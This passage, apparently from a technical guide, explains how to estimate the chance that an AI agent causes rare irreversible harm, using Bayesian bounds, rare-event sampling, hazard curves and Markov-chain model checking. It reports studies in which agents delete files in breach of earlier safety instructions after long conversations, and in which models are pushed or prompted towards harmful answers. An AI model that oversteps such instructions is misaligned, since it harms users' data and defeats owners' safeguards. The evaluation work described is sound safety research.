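To combine P₀ with a clean test record, an assessor needs a prior for the hazard q that the system has if it is faulty. Experts have little basis for choosing one, so Strigini and Povyakalo look for the prior that gives the worst prediction. They prove that it puts all the remaining probability on a single value of q. After n clean cycles, the chance of m more is then

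> [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^n]

and the assessor uses the q that makes this smallest. It isn't a very high q, because the test would almost certainly have exposed such a fault, and it isn't a very low one, because such a fault would hardly ever do harm. The worst fault is rare enough to get through the test and common enough to matter afterwards.

Suppose the owner is only 90% sure that the deletion program has no relevant fault, and wants a 99% chance of a year without harm. By this formula, about 3.4 agent-years without harm are enough. In the worst case, the fault causes harm about once every 3.7 agent-years. Such a fault has a 40% chance of staying hidden during the test, so a clean record lowers the probability that it exists from 10% to 4.3%. If it does exist, it has a 23.5% chance of causing harm in the next year. The overall chance of harm in that year is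 therefore 4.3% times 23.5%, or about 1%, which is the most the owner accepts.

This is an example of *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, updates every prior that fits those beliefs with the test data, and reports the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the method in this general form. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing it and notes that others have used it to assess autonomous vehicles.

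A prior that looks pessimistic can lead an assessor to dangerously underestimate the risk. An assessor who knows nothing about q might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which implies that a faulty program fails in half of all cycles on average. Under this prior, even a short clean run makes a fault very unlikely. With P₀ at 90%, one clean year would reduce the chance of harm in the next year to about 6 in a million, compared with 2.6% under the worst-case prior.

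The method is conservative about everything except P₀, but it assumes independent cycles with a constant hazard. If the owner sets P₀ at 50% instead of 90%, the required test grows from 3.4 to 27 agent-years. If P₀ is zero, clean testing of any length gives no assurance in the worst case. Over very long horizons the prediction falls back to P₀, since a finite test can't exclude a fault that takes centuries to appear. A single failure invalidates the argument because it proves there is a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since engineers would normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product after such a failure.

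### Making rare failures easier to observe

Rare-event methods make failures more common during the test and then correct for having done so. *Importance sampling* draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often. If the original model produces an output y with probability p(y) and the altered model with probability q(y), each failure gets the weight p(y)/q(y):

> estimated failure probability = (1/N) × (sum of the weights of all failures among N samples)

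Suppose the original model produces one particular destructive command with probability 10⁻⁶ and the altered model produces it with probability 10⁻². About ten of 1,000 samples from the altered model contain the command. Each of these has a weight of 10⁻⁴, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimate comes to the correct value of 10⁻⁶. With direct sampling from the original model, the command would appear about once in a million outputs.

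Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, added a vector to the internal activations of five language models to push them towards harmful answers. Their estimates of the probability of a harmful answer generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. When harmful answers are rare, even 10,000 ordinary samples give only a rough estimate. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples, for example, give a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³ (the paper misprints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴).

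The serious danger is a kind of failure that the altered model hardly ever produces. Suppose the original model also destroys records with a different command, with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the altered model uses that command only once in a billion outputs. Nearly every test will miss it and give an estimate of 10⁻⁶, when the true total is 10⁻⁵. The method is still correct on average, because about one test in a million will find the command and give an absurdly high estimate, but someone who runs only one test cannot rely on that average.

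Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, measured how large the errors are. They trained altered versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, to produce a chosen event more often without straying too far from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Most were the appearance of a particular token, a word or piece of a word, in a text of up to 50 tokens. They could check their estimates for these events because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which let them calculate how likely a token was to appear without waiting to see it.

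For GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷, each estimate used 128 samples taken after training. The 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Direct sampling would need around 10¹¹ outputs to measure a one-in-a-billion event with a relative standard error of 10%. With training included, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

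Accuracy to within a factor of 16 is impressive for failures this rare, but a cautious owner with a limit of 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ would want an estimate 16 times lower, below about 7 × 10⁻⁸, before relying on it. Even an estimate that low would not be an upper bound because, as Yang and colleagues say, one can't tell from the observed weights whether the altered model has covered every way of failing. The weights also multiply from token to token and become unstable over long texts, so the method is better suited to a single deletion than to months of work.

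*Splitting* breaks a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a version called subset simulation, which writes a small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. In the three-state model of the records agent, records disappear only after the backup has failed. In ordinary running, the agent loses records about once in 46,000 hours. Testers who start each trial with a failed backup see a loss about once in 1,000 hours. They then multiply that rate by the share of time the agent spends with a failed backup to estimate the rate in ordinary running.

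Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply the idea to text as the model writes it:

1. Start N answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the unaltered model extend each answer by a stretch of text.
3. Group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, for instance using the model's internal activations.
4. Give every group about the same number of answers by copying some and dropping others. Divide each group's total weight equally among its answers.
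5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that are failures.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups, although a poor choice makes it noisier. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses splitting, but searches the model's activations because text is discrete and hard to search directly.

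A third approach extrapolates from the worst cases in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, generated queries meant to obtain instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query they measured the probability p of a harmful output, often using the probability of one specific answer as a stand-in. They converted the ten highest values to −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

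Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 34% of such forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. That error rate is still too high to use a forecast as a safety limit, but developers can use forecasts to identify which behaviours are likely to appear once many more people use the model.

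### Why test conditions must match use

Every figure in this section describes the agent under test conditions. Suppose one real input in 100,000 is of a kind that the tests never include and that always makes the agent destroy records. The agent could pass all 2.6 million test cycles, and any number of further cycles on the same inputs, and still have a hazard of 10⁻⁵. That is nearly nine times the limit and gives an 8.4% chance of harm in a year.

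Ladkin describes how this can happen with critical software that has a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records usually contain no examples of that combination. A customer whose inputs occasionally include it, but otherwise match the records, will see failures that the records gave no reason to expect. In another case, a developer assured assessors that some software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

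Language models can be sensitive to much smaller changes. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. Rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³, a factor of 300 million. Testing one wording therefore gives very little information about the others, so testers need to draw their inputs from the range that real users will produce.

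Testers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half of them, the bound from testing with no observed failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Ladkin lists perfect failure detection among the conditions for using these statistics. Testers can detect nearly all lost records by comparing the archive after every cycle with a copy kept elsewhere. Failures are much harder to detect when an agent sends email, because a confidential message to the wrong person may look like any other message in the log.

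## Checking whether the failure rate stays constant

Most of the estimates in the previous section assume that an agent is as likely to fail in its last cycle as in its first. If the failure rate changes during a run, an estimate based on a short test can be far too high or too low for a long run.

### Constant, falling and rising hazards

If the hazard is constant, an agent that has survived a thousand cycles is as likely to fail in the next one as a new agent. The hazard falls over time when defects cause early failures, as in manufactured products, and rises when parts wear out. A language-model agent's hazard could plausibly fall if its notes help it avoid repeating mistakes, or rise if the notes accumulate errors and its original instructions end up further back in its context.

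The *Weibull survival curve* covers all three cases with two numbers. The chance of getting to time t without failing is

> S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

and the hazard at time t is

> h(t) = (κ/λ) × (t/λ)^(κ−1)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape κ determines the trend. The hazard stays constant at 1/λ if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Each time the running time doubles, the hazard drops by about 24% if κ is 0.6 and rises by 41% if κ is 1.5.

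Suppose the records agent has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm in its first month. Over a year, its risk is 1.2% if the hazard is constant, 0.44% if κ is 0.6 and 4.1% if κ is 1.5. The owner's limit is 1%, so the owner could accept or reject the agent on the same month of evidence, depending on κ. Even with a falling hazard, the agent is certain to fail eventually if it runs forever, because the cumulative Weibull hazard grows without limit.

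### The dispute over METR's task data

The best-known data on how AI agents fail as tasks get longer come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives agents tasks, mainly in software, and measures or estimates how long each one takes a human. An agent's *50% horizon* is the human completion time at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts a 50% success rate.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation of these data: an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small ones that all had to succeed.

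If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated these horizons at 15 minutes and 59 minutes. Ord considered the resulting ratio of about 0.25 close enough given the noise. The human results fit less well. Humans succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

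Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a κ below 1 for every model. The leading AI models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had 0.37. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that this effect is stronger in humans. More capable models had lower hazards throughout, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

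Ord changed his mind within weeks. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), put the typical κ for AI agents at about 0.6 and said that a value significantly below 1 for every single model was convincing. For a task x times as long as the 50% horizon, the Weibull success rate is 0.5^(x^κ), which gives:

| Task length | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | AI agents (κ = 0.6) | Humans (κ = 0.37) |
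|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the 50% horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

For a fixed 50% horizon, a falling hazard means more failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and fewer on longer ones than a constant hazard would give. On a task one hundredth as long as the horizon, an agent with κ = 0.6 fails 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for an agent with a constant hazard.

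METR uses a different curve, the *log-logistic*, in which the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven others. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that the two curves predicted results about equally well on tasks left out of the fit.

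According to Ord, the 99% horizon, meaning the longest task an agent can complete with 99% reliability, is one twentieth as long under the Weibull fit as under the log-logistic fit. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but concedes that the data don't settle which curve fits better.

More data of the same kind would help only slowly. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The enlarged suite that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, and METR measured human completion times for only five of the 31 that last eight hours or more.

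The fits are also sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The log-logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures flatten the entire curve and move its midpoint toward longer tasks.

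### How a mixed population imitates a falling hazard

A group's failure rate can fall even though no member is getting safer. Suppose a records agent has a constant hazard of 10⁻⁶ per hourly cycle in 90% of its deployments and 10⁻³ in the other 10%, perhaps because of a bad configuration, and nobody knows which deployments have the higher hazard.

The average hazard in the first hour is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Assuming that this rate continues gives a 59% chance of harm in a year for a randomly chosen deployment, but the correct figure is about 11%. Nearly all of the bad deployments fail during the year, which contributes 10 percentage points, and the good ones add less than one.

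The average hazard falls because the bad deployments drop out:

| Hours since launch | Share of bad deployments among the survivors | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5,000 | 0.08% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8,760 | 0.002% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

An analyst who looks only at the end of the year makes the opposite mistake. The surviving deployments now meet the owner's limit of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶, but that doesn't mean the agent has learned to be careful. Applying the late rate to a new batch of deployments gives a predicted yearly risk of 0.9%, about a twelfth of the true figure.

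Ord already warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that the same thing could happen with tasks. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hard ones account for many of the early failures, and the combined curve flattens even if the hazard within each task is constant.

Zhao (2026) proved that this warning is correct in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If a Weibull curve fitted to tasks of different lengths has a shape parameter κ of 0.6, the κ within each task could be 0.6 or anything higher, including values above 1. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty between tasks, and the fitted κ was 0.53. Differences in difficulty between tasks could therefore be enough to produce Hamilton's κ values for AI agents.

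Running each task several times gives more information. If the hazard is constant within every task, the chance of passing twice at a given task length should equal the chance of passing once at double that length, for tasks of the same kind. The matching length would instead be 3.2 times the original if the hazard falls within tasks with a shape parameter of 0.6, and 1.4 times if it rises with a shape parameter of 2.

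Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no reliable evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. Several of them suggested a rising hazard for the strongest models. When Zhao compared runs from separate batches, he found a rising hazard for all five such models in METR's older data and for three of five in the newer data. But when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, the rising hazard no longer appeared for any of the ten strongest models in the newer data.

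Even this test works only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked that kind of assumption with chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The language model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of 24 steps and 100 of 48 steps, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in 96-step tasks than in 48-step tasks. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

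So longer tasks can be harder from the first step, which makes success drop faster with length even if the hazard never rises during a run. METR's data show only whether each run succeeded, so they can't separate this initial difficulty from changes in the hazard during a run. Hamilton and Ord may still be right that hazards fall within a task, but the curves they relied on don't show it.

These data are about failures on tasks of different lengths, whereas the owner of the records agent worries about harm during one long run. An agent that gives up after ten minutes fails METR's task without harming anyone, and one that deletes something valuable before finishing the job may well pass. METR also measures task length in human working time, and METR (2026) warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. Therefore, neither 1 nor 0.6 is a usable value of κ for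 the owner's guarantee.

### Evidence that rates rise within a run

Some experiments change the earlier part of a run and measure the effect on the next action. Shen and colleagues, whose theorem on hazard floors appeared earlier, built one such test around forgotten safety instructions. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to back up a data file and then delete it. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. The backup instruction still applies.

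There are 103 such scenarios, covering files, email, finance, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. Each comes in four versions, which makes 412 instances. The versions differ only in whether the conversation in between is short or about 6,000 tokens long, and whether the final request repeats the safety instruction. The long conversations are harmless chat on subjects such as the literature of Kyoto, and nobody tries to trick the agent in any version.

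Shen and colleagues ran every instance five times on seven models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the safety instruction.

| Model | Short history, not repeated | Long history, repeated | Long history, not repeated | Long history, not repeated, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
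| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 7.2 |

GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe completions rose twelvefold when the history was long and the user did not repeat the instruction. Neither condition raised the rate on its own. Testers who start every trial with a fresh conversation would miss this increase. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are less informative because it made no meaningful progress in half of its runs with a long history and no reminder.

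The guard in the last column has two layers. A language model reads each user message and stores any lasting safety rule. When a later task matches a stored rule, the guard adds the rule to the request. An ordinary program then checks each action the agent proposes. If the agent tries to delete a file without a backup, the program makes the backup first or blocks the deletion.

On Qwen3.5-4B, reminders alone cut unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3%, the program alone cut them to 2.1%, and the two together cut them to 1.9%. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 47% to 81%, so the guard did more than block work. However, the program can enforce only the rules that the language model recognised and stored.

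GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 guarded runs. If the runs were independent, the formula for a clean record gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. But the runs include five attempts at each scenario, and these are unlikely to be independent. If the repeats add no information, the bound rises to 2.9%. Both bounds are more than a hundred times higher than the records agent's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per deletion.

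The benchmark compares only two history lengths and does not measure the failure rate throughout a run, so it shows that the rate can rise, but not how fast or whether it levels off. An agent that works for months may accumulate far more than 6,000 tokens, though it may also summarise or discard old text.

A model's own errors can also raise its failure rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

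A constant error rate could produce that result, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, giving credit for a correct addition even if the total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. One possible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text's existing patterns, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them.

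Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old answers from the history helped the other models, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. The task also matters. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models could keep a counter that rose by one at each step but failed at the running total used by Sinha and colleagues.

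Reasoning doesn't guarantee a constant hazard, though. Both of Zhao's models reasoned before answering, and they still failed at a higher rate later in a run. If the average hazard stayed constant or fell, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In Zhao's first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the chance of getting all 48 right was on average about 50 percentage points below that square, so the hazard must have risen on at least some of the chains. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task.

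No one would include a wrong sum in the unsafe set, but harmless errors like this can accumulate while the agent is still safe and make serious harm more likely later. For example, the records agent might wrongly note that last night's backup succeeded. Nothing is lost at that point, but the agent could lose data weeks later if it relies on the note to decide what it can delete.

### How to test for a trend in operating records

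Irreversible harm is too rare to reveal a trend. Suppose the failure rate doubles between the first and second halves of the year. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a simple test at the 5% level, the owner would need to observe about 60 irreversible failures. At the highest rate the owner accepts, one failure per hundred agent-years, that would take 6,000 agent-years. The owner should instead look for a trend in near misses, such as when the guard blocks an attempt to delete a file that has no backup.

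If near misses occur independently at a constant rate per cycle, and the agents ran equally many cycles in each half of the year, each near miss is equally likely to fall in either half. Suppose 12 of 16 near misses came in the second half. Under a constant rate, the chance of 12 or more is 3.8%, so the owner has some reason to suspect that the rate rose. If 60% of the cycles were in the second half, the owner would use 60% instead of one half in the calculation, and the same split would no longer be surprising.

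Counting near misses also avoids the mixed-population problem, provided that they don't end the run. A badly configured deployment stays in the records all year and contributes equally to both halves of the year. But one false note can cause a dozen near misses in a day, and treating them as independent would make the effect of that note look like a trend. The safest remedy is to count only the first near miss in each run, although this brings back the mixed-population problem, because the worst deployments drop out of the count first.

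When each run has at most one event, the *Kaplan–Meier curve* estimates survival without assuming how the hazard changes over time. At each event time, the analyst multiplies the survival estimate by the share of runs still under observation that did not have the event. If two of 80 runs have their first near miss in the same cycle, the estimate falls by a factor of 78/80. Runs that stopped for other reasons count until they stopped. Plotting the negative logarithm of the survival estimate against time gives a roughly straight line if the hazard is constant. The plot gets steeper over time if the hazard rises and flatter if it falls.

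A regression can also allow for differences in workload or configuration. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used one to study when agents chose to end an episode of up to 20 steps. If h is the hazard of that event in step t, the model is

> ln(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x describes a condition of the run, such as the type of work, and its β measures how strongly that condition affects the odds of the event. The values α₁, α₂ and so on show the trend that remains after adjusting for these conditions. For an agent with thousands of cycles, the analyst would use one α for each week or month. The conditions should include the model version, since an update halfway through the year can look like ageing. The regression can adjust only for recorded conditions, so a falling α may still mean that the worst deployments have dropped out.

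An experiment is more convincing than records alone. For benchmarks, Zhao recommends giving the agent the same task at two lengths and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. The owner of the records agent could adapt this by giving each of 100 staged deletion jobs several times to a fresh copy of the agent and several times to a copy that carries six months of notes. For each job, the owner subtracts the aged copy's success rate from the fresh copy's. If age makes no difference and the runs are independent, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The owner can then flip the signs at random thousands of times and see how often the average is at least as large as the real one. In Zhao's first arithmetic experiment, the success rate was higher on the shorter task for 65 chains and lower for 17, and we would expect none of 20,000 random flips to match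 a result that lopsided.

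## Computing the chance of reaching an unsafe state

Irreversible harm is too rare for most owners to measure directly, but the events that lead to it are often common enough to count. The records agent's backup might fail every few days, while the agent loses records only about once in a decade. An analyst who knows how often each of these events happens can model them as a Markov chain and calculate the chance of harm over any horizon.

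### The risk, cycle by cycle

Suppose the owner has replaced the backup system from the earlier example with a better one. In the "degraded" state the backup has failed, and in the "unsafe" state records are gone for good. In each hourly cycle the agent moves between states with these chances:

| From | To normal | To degraded | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Degraded | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
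| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let x_k(s) be the chance that an agent now in state s is in the unsafe state at some point in the next k cycles. With no cycles left, x₀ is 1 in the unsafe state and 0 in the other two. Each further cycle averages the previous values over the possible next states:

> x_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × x_{k−1}(s′)

With one cycle left, the chance of reaching the unsafe state is 0.001 from degraded and still zero from normal, because the agent can't get from normal to unsafe in a single cycle. With two cycles left, it is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 from normal and 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.001 = 0.001049 from degraded. With three, it is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001049 = 0.00002039 from normal. A computer can repeat the same calculation for more cycles.

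| Cycles | Chance of harm from normal | Chance of harm from degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1000% |
| 2 | 0.0010% | 0.1049% |
| 3 | 0.0020% | 0.1061% |
| 4 | 0.0031% | 0.1071% |
| 24 | 0.024% | 0.128% |
| 8,760 | 8.7% | 8.8% |

This procedure is called *value iteration*. The yearly risk of 8.7% is nearly nine times the owner's limit, even though the backup works 99% of the time and usually recovers within an hour or two.

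### Mean time to harm and the long-run rate

The average number of cycles until harm follows from a similar argument. From either safe state, the agent uses up one cycle and then has the average remaining time of wherever it lands:

> m(normal) = 1 + 0.99 × m(normal) + 0.01 × m(degraded)
>
> m(degraded) = 1 + 0.95 × m(normal) + 0.049 × m(degraded)

The first equation simplifies to m(normal) = 100 + m(degraded). Substituting this into the second gives m(degraded) = 96,000 cycles, so m(normal) = 96,100 cycles.

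An agent with an 8.7% risk of causing harm each year has a mean time to harm of about 11 years, which sounds much safer. The time to harm varies widely, and about 63% of such agents cause harm before the mean. To keep the risk in one year below 1%, the mean time to harm has to be at least about 100 years.

In the table, the risk for an agent that starts in the normal state soon grows by almost the same amount each cycle. This is because, among agents that have not yet caused harm, the share that is degraded settles at about 1.04% within a few cycles, whatever state they started in. Each degraded agent has a 0.001 chance of causing harm in the next cycle, so the hazard for the whole group is 0.0104 × 0.001, or about 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ per cycle.

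The exact rate comes from the part of the transition table that covers only the safe states:

> Q = [0.99  0.01 ; 0.95  0.049]

The two *eigenvalues* of Q, the factors by which it multiplies certain mixtures of states, are the solutions of λ² − 1.039λ + 0.03901 = 0, which are 0.9999896 and 0.039. The larger is the chance that a surviving agent survives one more cycle once the mixture has settled, and subtracting it from 1 gives the hazard of 1.04 × 10⁻⁵. The smaller is the factor by which the starting state's influence shrinks each cycle, about 26-fold, so that influence is almost gone after three cycles.

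*Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) states the general theorem for finite chains with one absorbing state. If every safe state can lead to every other, and the chain does not cycle through its states with a fixed period, the survivors settle into a single mixture of safe states, called the *quasi-stationary distribution*, and then fail at a constant rate. The badly configured deployments in the previous section break the first condition, because a bad deployment never turns into a good one.

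*Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) proves that once the mixture has settled, the last safe state before a failure is independent of when the failure happens. An investigator therefore also can't infer the cause of a failure from its timing. If a fleet's early failures mostly came from one state and its late ones from another, the mixture had not settled or the chain is wrong.

### How long a walking machine stays up

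Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, applied this calculation to a simulated rimless wheel, one of the simplest models of walking. The wheel has eight spokes and rolls downhill from one spoke to the next, and each of these steps is one cycle. It would roll forever on a constant slope of 8 degrees, but Byl and Tedrake drew a new slope for every step, with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees.

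They divided the wheel's speed into 250 values, added an absorbing state for a wheel that fails to complete a step, and computed the chance of moving from each speed to every other. The eigenvalue that gives the survival rate per step was 0.999998446, so the wheel takes a mean of about 643,600 steps to fail. At that rate, it has about a 1.5% chance of failing in its first 10,000 steps. The next eigenvalue was about 0.5, so the influence of the starting speed roughly halved with each step.

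Most failures came suddenly from ordinary speeds, so an alarm for nearly stopped wheels would have missed most of them. Numerical precision also limits the calculation. The mean time to failure rose steeply on smoother ground, and above about 10¹⁴ steps the software could not distinguish the eigenvalue from 1.

*Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (Talele and Byl, 2019) applies the method to a simulated two-legged walker controlled by a neural network. Each cycle is two footsteps, with a 60% chance of a hard push. To list the states, Talele and Byl simulated every possible push from a starting state, added each resulting state that was far enough from those already listed, and merged the others with the nearest listed state. They repeated this from every new state until no more appeared. The walker fell after about 32 cycles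 on average when its network was trained without pushes, and after about 10,467 when it was trained with them. These figures are estimates, not guaranteed bounds, because merging nearby states ignores the differences between them.

### When the agent has choices

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the records agent can stop work while the backup is down, which cuts the hourly chance of losing records from 0.001 to 0.0001. The chance of recovery stays at 0.95. To find the worst-case risk, the analyst takes the most dangerous action in every state:

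> x_k(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × x_{k−1}(s′)

The result for a year is still 8.7%, because the worst policy is to carry on working when the backup is down. Taking the minimum over policies instead gives 0.91%, for an agent that always stops. Whether the agent meets the owner's 1% limit therefore depends entirely on what it does in those 90 or so hours a year. The owner can use the lower figure for a conventional controller whose program always stops, but the worst case is the right figure for a language model unless something outside the model forces it to stop.

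A designer who is choosing the policy usually wants the agent to finish a job as well as stay safe, and so needs the best reach-avoid probability. Let v_k(s) be the best chance of reaching the target within k cycles without first entering the unsafe set. It is always 1 in the target and 0 in the unsafe set, and v₀ is 0 everywhere else. For the remaining states,

> v_k(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × v_{k−1}(s′)

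The action that achieves the maximum in each state, with k cycles left, is the best policy.

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* of how a deadline changes that policy. A system can attempt a task in two ways. A safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1 and otherwise has to start again. A risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails permanently. With unlimited attempts, the best policy always uses the safe procedure and succeeds with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. With only one attempt, the risky procedure is better because its chance of success is 0.5 rather than 0.3. With two attempts, the best policy tries the safe procedure first and, if it has to start again, switches to the risky one, for an overall success probability of 0.6.

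That plan also fails permanently 40% of the time. Using the safe procedure twice succeeds less often, at 48%, but it fails permanently only 16% of the time and leaves the task unfinished the other 36%. The reach-avoid recursion scores an unfinished task the same as a permanent failure, so near a deadline it will select a plan with more permanent failures if that plan also succeeds more often. If the harm is irreversible, the owner should set a separate limit on it and look for the policy most likely to succeed within that limit. Forejt and colleagues describe multi-objective methods that do this.

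### Writing the requirement for a model checker

A probabilistic model checker carries out these calculations automatically. PRISM has been available since 2001, and Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, give a tutorial on Storm, which is about ten years old. In PRISM's language, the whole chain takes a few lines:

```
dtmc
module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 normal, 1 degraded, 2 unsafe
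  [] s=0 -> 0.99:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> 0.95:(s'=0) + 0.049:(s'=1) + 0.001:(s'=2);
  [] s=2 -> 1:(s'=2);
endmodule
label "unsafe" = s=2;
```

The requirement itself is a formula in *PCTL*, or probabilistic computation tree logic. The owner's limit becomes

> P<=0.01 [ F<=8760 "unsafe" ]

F means "eventually", and the number after it limits the cycles. The formula is false for this chain. PRISM's *The P operator* explains that if the agent has choices, the formula is true only when the probability limit holds under every possible policy. To get the worst-case probability instead of a yes or no, the analyst uses Pmax=? [ F<=8760 "unsafe" ]. A reach-avoid question uses U, which means "until". For example, Pmax=? [ !"unsafe" U "done" ] gives the highest probability of reaching "done" without first entering an unsafe state.

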